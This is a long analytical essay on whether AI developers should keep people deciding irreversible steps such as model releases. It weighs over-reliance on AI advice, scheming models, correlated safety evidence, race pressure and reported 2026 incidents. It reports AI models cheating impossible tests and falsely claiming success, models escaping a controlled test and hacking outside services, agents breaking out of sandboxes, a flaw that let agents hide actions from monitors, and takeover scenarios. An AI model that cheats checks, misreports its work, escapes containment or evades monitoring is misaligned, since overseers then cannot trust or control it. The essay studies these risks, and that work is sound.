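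Experience helps people somewhat in rejecting incorrect AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* defines over-reliance as accepting such advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared over-reliance among tutors and people recruited online as they judged tutoring tasks. When the AI gave a wrong answer without reasons, tutors also answered wrongly 66% of the time and the online participants 75.5% of the time. Participants who saw no AI suggestion did significantly better on these questions. When the AI gave its reasoning in text, the tutors' advantage was no longer statistically significant.

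A release committee also has to be willing to say it doesn't know yet, because waiting for more evidence is often the best choice before an irreversible step. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that advice makes people less willing to give that answer, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid to be accurate.

Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on release decisions. Staff at an AI company know their subject, can take days over a decision and rerun a test they doubt, so they may do better than people pricing cars. But they rarely find out whether they were right, so it is harder for them to learn when to trust the advice.

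According to *Show me the evidence* (2026), researchers have mainly tried to reduce over-reliance on AI by getting people to weigh the evidence themselves or by helping them judge how reliable the AI is. Mishra and colleagues note that "cognitive forcing", which makes it harder to accept advice without thinking, reduces over-reliance but takes more effort. A release committee that uses it will decide more carefully and more slowly.

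### What a veto is worth

Counting right and wrong answers equally makes sense for car prices, but a wrong release can cost far more than a wrong refusal. Take the earlier example of a permanent release that gains 10 if the model is sound and loses 100 if it isn't. Suppose that 95% of the AI's recommendations to release are right. A developer that always follows them gains, on average,

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = +4.5.

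Now suppose that staff can refuse. They wrongly refuse 5% of the sound models and stop 40% of the bad ones. They make the right choice only about 92% of the time, so by a simple count they are worse than the AI. But the average result improves:

0.95 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.60 × 100 ≈ +6.0.

If staff stop a fraction c of the bad models and refuse a fraction w of the sound ones, the veto pays off when

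0.05 × c × 100 > 0.95 × w × 10,

which means that c must be more than 1.9 times w. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, staff would have to be more than 19 times as likely to refuse a bad model as a sound one. If the developer can withdraw the model in time, so that a bad release costs only 5, they would have to be more than 38 times as likely.

People can be worse judges than AI and still add value by vetoing irreversible releases, while the same veto over reversible ones would mostly get in the way. This is a good argument for the reversible-only rule, but it depends on people catching a reasonable share of the AI's mistakes. If staff refused 5% of the sound models and stopped only 5% of the bad ones, the average would fall to about +4.3, slightly worse than with no veto.

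### When advice becomes a decision

The critics can answer that a project must wait while staff properly examine the evidence for each recommendation. Staff could keep the project moving quickly by accepting recommendations unexamined, as experienced users of Claude Code accept its individual actions in over 40% of sessions, but then the AI has in effect made the decisions.

Kokotajlo describes how a decision handoff could happen without anyone choosing it. In a scenario by his group, an oversight committee in 2028 has legal authority over a group of superintelligent systems. Whenever the committee objected in the past, the AI patiently explained why the objection was wrong, and the members eventually agreed. By the time the AI negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart, the members have stopped objecting. This is a decision handoff in his sense, although the committee keeps its legal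 authority.

Trust handoff, the point at which an AI could do serious harm if it chose to, can come much earlier than the handoff of decisions. Kokotajlo wants separate terms for the two partly to answer people who say a plan is safe because a human will always be in the loop. Even if a developer follows the reversible-only rule and its staff make every release decision, the agents that run its experiments and security may already be able to undermine the developer.

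Several commenters on Kokotajlo's draft doubted that his terms are clear enough. One pointed out that a company's employees could destroy it if they all agreed to, yet nobody says the shareholders have handed over trust. This commenter would rather ask how much oversight there is, how well the checks and balances work, and whether power lies with one AI or with many competing ones. Kokotajlo agreed that better terms would help but thinks his own are meaningful.

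Another commenter suggested a third kind, "epistemic handoff". A president who makes all his own decisions from an AI's briefings may have given the AI most of the power to decide. This is the most serious problem for defenders of the reversible-only rule, because under it AI would prepare almost everything that staff read before a release.

Greenblatt named three conditions for a full decision handoff to go well. The AI must be wise and competent on questions that are extremely hard to check, such as what a company's safety strategy should be. It must really be trying to do what people want on those questions, and it must not be seeking power for itself. He thinks the first two conditions may be harder to meet in practice than the last. An AI that fails either of those two would also give bad advice, and people would have trouble noticing.

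Most reviews of AI advice fall between full examination and blind acceptance. Kokotajlo treats handing off decisions as a spectrum, in which people keep more of a decision the more effort they put into it and the more views of their own they hold.

Staff can also split the release decision into parts. They can quickly rerun the test code to check the reported score, or have ordinary software do it. They need much longer to judge whether a model that is honest in tests will also be honest with customers. Splitting the decision leaves them more time for that judgment, but this helps only if they are good at it.

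### How sound research can support a bad release

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026), examines a plan in which agents do a growing share of alignment research. Each generation of agents produces the evidence that the next one is safe. People, and later the agents themselves, combine this evidence into an overall safety assessment, such as a safety case, to estimate the probability that the next generation isn't scheming.

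Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could lead to a disastrous release even if the agents aren't sabotaging the work. Their argument rests on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and on which people's judgment is systematically flawed. Two such tasks matter most for a release. Researchers can't directly measure whether a very capable AI would cause harm, so they must judge how much substitutes such as honesty tests reveal. They must also combine many pieces of evidence that may share the same weakness.

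Scientists usually correct such mistakes eventually. Most physicists in the 19th century believed light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. They gave up the idea only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. The mistake did little harm in the meantime, but a developer that makes a comparable mistake about its next model may release the model before anyone notices.

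*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the institute's alignment team, explains why capability research has an advantage. Someone training an AI to make money can let it trade with imaginary funds, then real funds, and later let it run a company. Each stage is riskier and more informative than the last, and even careless developers can learn something before a disaster. Alignment researchers can't release a misaligned superintelligence, watch what happens and correct it.

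People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why those in AI research may be harder to find:

- Training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that survive tend to be the ones reviewers miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is taking a test.
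- Agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes.
- Agents produce far more research, so reviewers have less time for each result and connections between results are harder to spot.
- Some arguments about superintelligent AI may be too difficult for any person to follow.

The training effect weakens the veto because staff catch a smaller share of bad recommendations but are no less likely to refuse good ones.

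The evidence that agents already make such errors is only suggestive. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. Both figures come from the models' developers. Bowkis and colleagues accept that people can catch many current errors fairly easily, but they predict that this will get harder.

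Carlsmith is more optimistic about empirical alignment research because he thinks much of it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He still expects it to be harder to evaluate than other science. His point applies best to single experiments, such as whether a training method reduced deception in a small model, and less well to combining hundreds of them into one estimate of a new model's safety.

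### Ten papers that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming. All ten may be correct, but an estimate based on them could still be badly wrong if they all rely on the same theory of how models behave.

Suppose the developer initially puts the chance of scheming at 20%. Each of ten papers then reports a result that is three times as likely from a model that isn't scheming as from one that is. If the papers are independent, their combined results are 3^10, or about 59,000, times as likely from a model that isn't scheming, and the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 236,000.

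Now suppose that all ten papers depend on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, a schemer would produce the same reassuring results as a safe model. Even if the results would otherwise rule out scheming completely, the chance of scheming is still

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

A thousand more papers that rely on the same assumption wouldn't lower the chance that a model is scheming. If a release gains 10 from a safe model and loses 1,000 from a schemer, the developer should go ahead only when that chance is below about 1%. A committee that treated the papers as independent would value the release at about +10, but it is worth about −15 because the chance of scheming is about 2.5%.

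The assumption could also fail suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once.

This weakens the defenders' case. Each of the ten experiments is reversible because agents can rerun it, but the release puts the results into effect, along with any mistakes in them. The share of work that AI does reversibly therefore doesn't measure how safe the rule is, because errors in that work accumulate in the few decisions that people still make.

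It also weakens the critics' claim that people are the problem. An AI that decided on the release would rely on the same ten papers. If it came from the same model family as the agents that wrote them, it would probably share those agents' blind spots and might find the papers even more convincing than staff did. Much of the value of a good decision comes from good evidence, which giving AI the final decision doesn't improve.

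### Training agents to judge better

Bowkis and colleagues think better human review probably won't be enough. They suggest choosing and training reviewers carefully, designing tools that point them to the important choices in a piece of research, and using structured group discussion. But they expect the limits of human judgment to remain, so they want to make the agents themselves reliable on fuzzy tasks.

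One approach is generalisation: training agents on tasks that people can check and hoping the skill carries over to related, harder ones. For example, a developer could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then have it design a better test. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent will learn to predict something else. The developer also can't confirm that the skill carried over unless they can judge the harder task.

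The other approach is scalable oversight, which breaks a hard judgment into easier ones that people can check. One version is debate, which Buhl and Pfau based their earlier safety case on. Debate suits a chain of reasoning in which each step is either right or wrong. But a safety assessment is built from probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways, and existing methods don't combine these well. People could use debate to confirm that each of the ten papers is right and still miss the assumption the papers share.

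One of their research proposals would also help with the delay at the release decision. An agent would periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to capture the same findings. Developers could score the new studies by how well a second agent, given only those studies, predicts the original conclusions. Staff would have less to read and fewer hidden connections to worry about, but they would depend on the agent to keep what mattered. Nobody has yet shown that this works for safety research.

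### Discounting and testing the evidence

Defenders can reply that staff who know AI-written research contains hidden errors will give it less weight than its volume suggests. In the example, a committee that counted the ten papers as two would put the chance of scheming at about 2.7%, close to the correct figure, and would refuse the release.

But this discount would be too large if the shared assumption had only a 1% chance of being wrong. The true chance of scheming would then be about 0.25%, and the committee would refuse a release worth about +7.5. A general discount prevents overconfidence by giving up some of the research's value. To choose the right discount, staff have to judge how likely the shared assumption is to be wrong, which is the kind of judgment that Bowkis and colleagues think people make badly.

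Testing the assumption works better. If agents could show that its chance of being wrong is 1% rather than 10%, the value of the release would rise from −15 to +7.5. No number of further papers that rely on the assumption could achieve that. Suppose the ten papers assume that a method that makes small models honest also works on large ones. Agents could try the method on progressively larger models, and the reversible-only rule would let them do so without asking.

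Staff can also test themselves by having one group of agents hide errors in a collection of research papers, then seeing how many they find with help from other agents. Bowkis and colleagues propose this as a way to learn which errors escape review. A developer could also use it to estimate c, the share of bad recommendations that its staff catch, before relying on their veto. The estimate would probably be too high, since agents told to hide errors may not produce the ones that training makes hardest to see.

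Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is. *Automation collapse* warns that an agent might get a mostly well-aligned model to misbehave by constructing a situation that would hardly ever arise in practice. Staff would have to understand in detail how the agent built the situation to know that they could ignore the result.

These replies solve much of the problem for assumptions that staff have noticed and can test safely. They don't help with assumptions nobody has noticed, and they only partly help staff predict whether a model more capable than all its predecessors will behave like them. Staff can learn more about a new model from evidence about the previous one if the gap in capability is small. A developer can keep the gap small by training and assessing more intermediate models, but its staff then have more releases to decide on.

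## Whether a developer that limits its AI can keep up with rivals

People need time to decide on each extra release, and the critics' last premise is that rivals won't wait. A careful developer that moves slowly may lose its lead to a less careful one, which then causes the harm the careful developer wanted to prevent. A developer that expects this may also drop the rule in advance, whether or not that makes anyone safer.

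### Why avoiding deference might become uncompetitive

In an essay published through Redwood Research in February 2026, Greenblatt argues that as AI systems become more capable, developers will find it uncompetitive and then infeasible to avoid deferring to them on more and more decisions. His main concern is what he calls exogenous risks, rather than market share. These are dangers from outside the project, such as another developer's misaligned AI, a foreign adversary or terrorists who misuse AI. He thinks somebody has to deal with them, and that doing so roughly requires staying ahead of rivals, either by moving faster or by slowing them down.

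Greenblatt guesses that AI systems only about as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times faster than people, and a company could run many copies. If a person has to understand each important choice before it takes effect, the copies have to wait. At first, people could do part of the work, such as making the strategic choices, while AI does the rest, but he expects this to become too slow.

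He thinks rushed deference is probably the best available strategy only for people who are very short of time and can't get more, and he doesn't argue for even that in the essay. He thinks rushing poses huge risks and would much rather have more time for safety work. He also mostly assumes that the AI isn't scheming, although he thinks scheming is probably most of the remaining risk for a careful developer with months of lead. If time had almost run out, he thinks deferring even to an AI that is probably scheming could make sense as a last resort.

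Greenblatt also accepts one long human stage, since he expects people to need at least a few months to make deference safe. By Amdahl's law, an AI that then worked 500 times faster than people would save little time over one that worked 20 times faster, because those months would take up most of the schedule. He therefore favours deferring to the weakest systems that can do the job, which are easier to oversee and less likely to be schemers. He objects to people holding up the work after that stage.

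In a footnote he considers something close to the reversible-only rule, in which people keep the ultimate strategic decisions and take AI's advice on them. He says this might be better but doubts that it would notably lower the standard the AI has to meet. The doubt is reasonable, because agents that run a company's experiments and security have to be trustworthy whoever approves a release. He is closer to the rule on decisions that people can correct. Where people would notice a failure before it did serious harm, he sees little reason to delay deferring to AI, because staff can work in parallel with it and then judge whether it is helping.

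### How much safety work has to fit into the lead

In another researcher's informal summary of Greenblatt's argument, a responsible company has a rival that is three months away from runaway self-improvement, in which AI systems rapidly build better versions of themselves. To be ready, the company needs breakthroughs that might take people 25 to 125 years, which is 100 to 500 times as long as the three months available.

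The summary combines three advantages to reach the necessary speed. AI systems would think 50 times faster than people, a workforce of 100,000 instead of 1,000 would get 10 to 20 times as much done, and working round the clock would triple output. Even the lowest product, 50 × 10 × 3 = 1,500, is more than enough, provided that the work never has to wait for computing or slow experiments.

Close human checking would use up that margin. To keep the danger from a scheming AI low, people would have to read the research, learn its techniques and build up intuitions about it. According to the summary, this is roughly as hard as doing the work. The summary's guess is that methods such as debate might allow a 10-fold speedup under close checking, but not a 100-fold one. At 10 times human speed, three months produce two and a half years of work, a tenth of the lower estimate and a fiftieth of the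 higher one.

These are all unmeasured judgments. Researchers don't know how many years of work would make a superhuman AI safe, and the author says the summary adds no rigour to the argument. Changing the guesses can easily change the conclusion. If the company needed 2.5 years of work instead of 25, a 10-fold speedup would finish it within the three months. With a one-year lead, 25 years of work would require a 25-fold speedup, which is between the two figures the summary compares.

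In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo doubts that people could solve alignment in a decade without AI. He thinks a billion honest AI researchers of human level, thinking 100 times faster than people, might plausibly do it in a few years. If he is right, a developer with a three-month lead couldn't finish the work in that time even with full deference to its AI, so dropping the reversible-only rule wouldn't be enough.

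The 10-fold limit also applies to close checking of all the conceptual work, but under the rule people need to examine only the irreversible decisions. How much this helps depends on how much of the research they have to understand to make those decisions. If they must work through 1% of 25 years of research at human speed, that alone takes three months, which is the whole lead. If 0.1% is enough, it takes nine days. Nobody can say in advance which figure is closer, because ten papers can share one mistaken assumption.

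### Twelve decisions and a ninety-day lead

The deception project has four reserved decisions, so a developer that repeats it for three successive models has twelve. If each decision takes five days and can't start until the previous one is finished, all twelve take 60 days. A developer that began with a 90-day lead would then have 30 days left for everything else. To fit 25 years of research into those 30 days, AI would have to work about 300 times faster than people, compared with about 100 times faster if it had the full 90 days.

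The result depends heavily on the length of the lead. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, links the available time to political will. A leading company acting alone might have 2 to 9 months, the US government might have 1 to 3 years, and strong international cooperation might give 10 years. The table shows how much of each lead the twelve decisions would use.

| Lead | Twelve decisions of 5 days each | Twelve decisions of 1 day each |
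|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 100% | 20% |
| 3 months | 67% | 13% |
| 9 months | 22% | 4% |
| 3 years | 5% | 1% |
| 10 years | 2% | 0.3% |

The critics are right that a company with two or three months can hardly spend five days on each decision. Faster preparation helps such a company a great deal, because cutting each decision from five days to one cuts the total from 60 days to 12. A developer with years to spare has much less reason to hurry its staff.

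The table assumes that the rival makes the same decisions instantly, but the leader loses only the extra time it takes compared with the rival. If the rival's staff spend two days on each decision, the leader loses 36 days instead of 60, and if they also spend five, it loses none. Pistillo and colleagues found that people still make the go/no-go decisions at the leading companies, so for now the leader's disadvantage is probably smaller than the table suggests. It would grow quickly if one rival automated those decisions.

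A developer may also be right to use up part of its lead. Greenblatt thinks it should use most of the lead to make deference safer or to solve earlier safety problems, and leave some for the AI systems. He tentatively guesses that well-prepared systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead, such as one month. By that guess, the 30 days left in the example would be just about enough. But the other 60 days make deference safer only if staff spend them examining evidence, rather than, for example, waiting a week for a meeting to make a decision.

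### When a delay is worth its cost

If each month of delay brings a 1% chance of a catastrophe that the developer would have prevented by finishing sooner, a one-week review adds about 0.25 percentage points of risk. The review is worth the delay if it lowers the chance of an irrecoverable error by more than that.

Let p be the chance that the decision, without the review, leads to an irrecoverable error, and c the share of such errors that the review catches. Let r be the outside danger per month and t the length of the review in months. The delay pays when

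p × c > r × t.

The table changes the inputs for a one-week review. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Case | p | c | r | Risk removed | Risk added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible release, careful review | 2% | 25% | 1% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Same release, weak review | 2% | 10% | 1% | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Same release, dangerous rival | 2% | 25% | 5% | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Riskier release, dangerous rival | 10% | 25% | 5% | 2.5 | 1.25 |
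| Reversible decision | 0.01% | 25% | 1% | 0.0025 | 0.25 |

The review is worthwhile only in the first and fourth cases. For the reversible decision, it wouldn't be worthwhile even if staff caught every error, which is the strongest reason to let AI make such decisions alone. For the irreversible decisions, whether it is worthwhile depends on whether the danger inside the project is larger than the danger outside it, and on whether staff catch enough errors.

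A developer could estimate c by planting errors, but the outside danger is harder to estimate and easier to inflate, since a company that wants to proceed can always describe its rivals as reckless. The estimate of outside danger should include only danger that finishing sooner would prevent. If the developer couldn't stop a rival's disaster even by finishing sooner, its delay adds nothing to the estimate, however dangerous the rival is.

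A company might also count losing the race as a catastrophe in itself. Greenblatt imagines leaders who would prefer a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% chance of AI takeover, to a 20% chance of building it with no risk of takeover. Such leaders would see almost any delay as unacceptable. The rest of the world, which cares little about who builds it, would choose differently.

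Danger may not arrive at a steady rate either. Greenblatt suggests a simpler picture in which the developer has to meet a deadline for one large outside risk. Suppose a rival will reach a dangerous capability on day 90, and the developer needs 25 days of AI work as well as its twelve decisions. If each decision takes five days, the developer finishes on day 85, and the reviews haven't made it miss the deadline. If each takes six days, it finishes on day 97, a week too late. With a steady danger of 1% a month, the same 12 extra days would have added only 0.4 percentage points of risk. A developer that doesn't know whether it faces a deadline should therefore save time early by shortening queues and meetings, because it may not be able to shorten a review later without defeating the review's purpose.

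### Trusting AI early and deferring to it late

The critics predict that competition will make developers give up human decision-making. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, expects developers to trust AI too early but hand over decisions too late. *Types of Handoff to AIs* describes a possible "worst of both worlds" period, in which AI systems control their own data centres and are allowed to improve themselves, so they could take over, while people still make decisions in the outside world.

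In the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, a company called OpenBrain has an AI that becomes able to take over around September 2027, when thousands of copies help run the company's network security and design their own successor. In the version where the company slows down, the oversight committee keeps objecting to its AI until July 2028. The group accepts that such a gap could be sensible, since a trustworthy AI may still have the wrong goals.

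Greenblatt, who worries about a similar bias, thinks that companies will keep building more powerful AI while putting off a deliberate handoff, because a handoff sounds scarier. This prediction is more worrying for the reversible-only rule than open abandonment, because a committee would still sign off on every release while competition wore down the controls that let people reverse anything. OpenAI has already announced a step in this direction. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the company said it expected models to drive most of its security work soon, including defence against other models.

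Developers have good reasons to give AI control of security, since people can't watch tens of thousands of agents. But people might not be able to undo that decision, so a developer that limits AI to reversible decisions has to leave it to people, along with decisions about releases. If the developer leaves people only the decisions that customers can see, it may lose the ability to enforce the limit.

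### Changing the pace for everyone

The calculations so far take the rival's speed as given, but the AI Futures Project thinks governments could change it. Its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, describes a "Plan A" in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends the plan but doesn't predict that it will happen.

The plan has four principles, which 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises:

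- Governments prohibit rapid bursts of progress driven by automated AI research.
- Companies publish what happens in the data centres where they train frontier models, including their training and alignment methods, but keep customers' data private.
- Several companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability.
- The slowdown stays reversible.

The last principle addresses the growth of computing power during any pause. If the deal collapsed, the race would restart with perhaps 10 to 100 times as much computing power and go even faster. Under the plan, each side would therefore hold kill switches for the data centres its rival had built since the deal. If the deal failed, both sides would use them to destroy the new capacity and return to roughly where they started.

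The authors also think that each country could check on the other. They estimate that about 99% of the computing that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. They expect the first verification hardware to cost single-digit billions of dollars, and later verification to cost 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre. They argue that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones.

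With such a deal in place, a developer could make its twelve decisions without rushing, since they would take up about 2% of a ten-year period. It would also have less use for a lead, because the plan deliberately lets others catch up. This answers the critics' premise, but the plan assumes they are right about what happens without a deal. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario, calls a joint regime with China the linchpin of the plan. In the scenario, the US government realises that it can't control the situation while the race continues.

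The authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo cites a risk of total catastrophe of about 15% even if it happened. Axios' *First look* points to a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China as obstacles. A commenter on the group's announcement suggested that a government alarmed enough to sign the agreement might take over the AI companies instead. So a developer choosing its policy now can't count on an agreement, although it can help bring one about.

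Kokotajlo also suggests a smaller step that doesn't need China's consent. The United States could limit its own companies first, for example by requiring them to use 80% of their computing power for customers and only 20% for research, and then invite China to match the rules. He thinks Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing one would slow the other. If he is right, the lead calculations overstate how much ground a leader loses by pausing when its rival copies it. The argument doesn't apply to a rival American company that does its own frontier research.

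### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

The two leading American developers slowed some of their work in 2026, which gives a rough test of whether competition makes slowing down impossible. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name. OpenAI then stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools.

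It also paused reinforcement learning (a training stage that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On August 18, its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued.

In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI again stopped both reinforcement learning on its frontier models and their use inside the company. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that work resumed on October 1.

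In late September the company also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) dates the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, to November 17, so customers waited about seven weeks for an update.

OpenAI says the stronger security brought "great cost and delays" to its frontier research, but it hasn't said how much of its lead it lost. The two training pauses total 25 days, which would be 28% of a 90-day lead if all other work had stopped too, but it hadn't. The permanent safeguards may cause more delay in the end. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. If computing is the bottleneck, the same computing budget does about 17% less work, which is like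 losing another 15 days out of 90.

Any competitive disadvantage is hard to see from outside. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most powerful of Anthropic's Fable models on a benchmark of multistep professional work, at a fraction of the price. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its public listing until the following year, but doesn't link the postponement to the pauses. A company can regain its place on a benchmark within weeks but still have lost research time that outsiders can't measure.

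Anthropic was also slowing some of its work, so these months don't show what happens to a developer that slows alone. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), citing Axios, reports that Anthropic postponed a stage of pre-training, the first and broadest part of training, to strengthen safety, and temporarily suspended some of the tests that gave its models internet access.

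OpenAI found errors during its autumn pause, and a delay has to uncover errors to be worthwhile. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these before it resumed. Agents did much of the searching, so the pause lasted days instead of months.

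It didn't settle whether the safeguards were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes.

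These episodes count against the critics' strongest prediction, that a developer under pressure won't accept any delay. They are weaker evidence that a developer would keep the reversible-only rule. OpenAI paused after its models had attacked other companies, and it had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The rule would require people to take their time over irreversible decisions even when nothing had gone wrong and a rival was about to release. No developer has yet shown that it will do that for long.

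OpenAI's monitoring procedure shows that people can make a decision themselves without taking five days. Automated monitors watch the training runs and tests in which its more capable models use tools. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This works because stopping is the default and people can restart the run later. Releases have no equivalent, because the safe default is to wait, and the developer loses its lead by waiting.

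By November, people at both companies were discussing longer limits, according to Axios, which spoke to more than two dozen people with knowledge of the discussions. Employees said the companies' unreleased models surpassed anything on the market in mathematics, science and AI research but had become harder to control in internal tests. The options under discussion were to keep future frontier models inside the laboratories or to stop training more advanced ones. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until people have reliable ways to control them. Neither company has committed to either option.

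Keeping a model inside the company would reduce sales, but it needn't slow research. An unreleased version of Claude helped the mathematician Levent Alpöge produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Exame, the communities behind the Lean proof-checking software say they have formally verified the proof. A developer could therefore refuse every public release and still compete with its rivals, with models available only to its staff and agents. Anthropic says keeping a system in-house doesn't remove the risks. For a developer that refused public releases, competitive pressure would be strongest on the decision to give a new model to its own agents. Customers and rivals can't see that decision, and the developer can only partly undo it.
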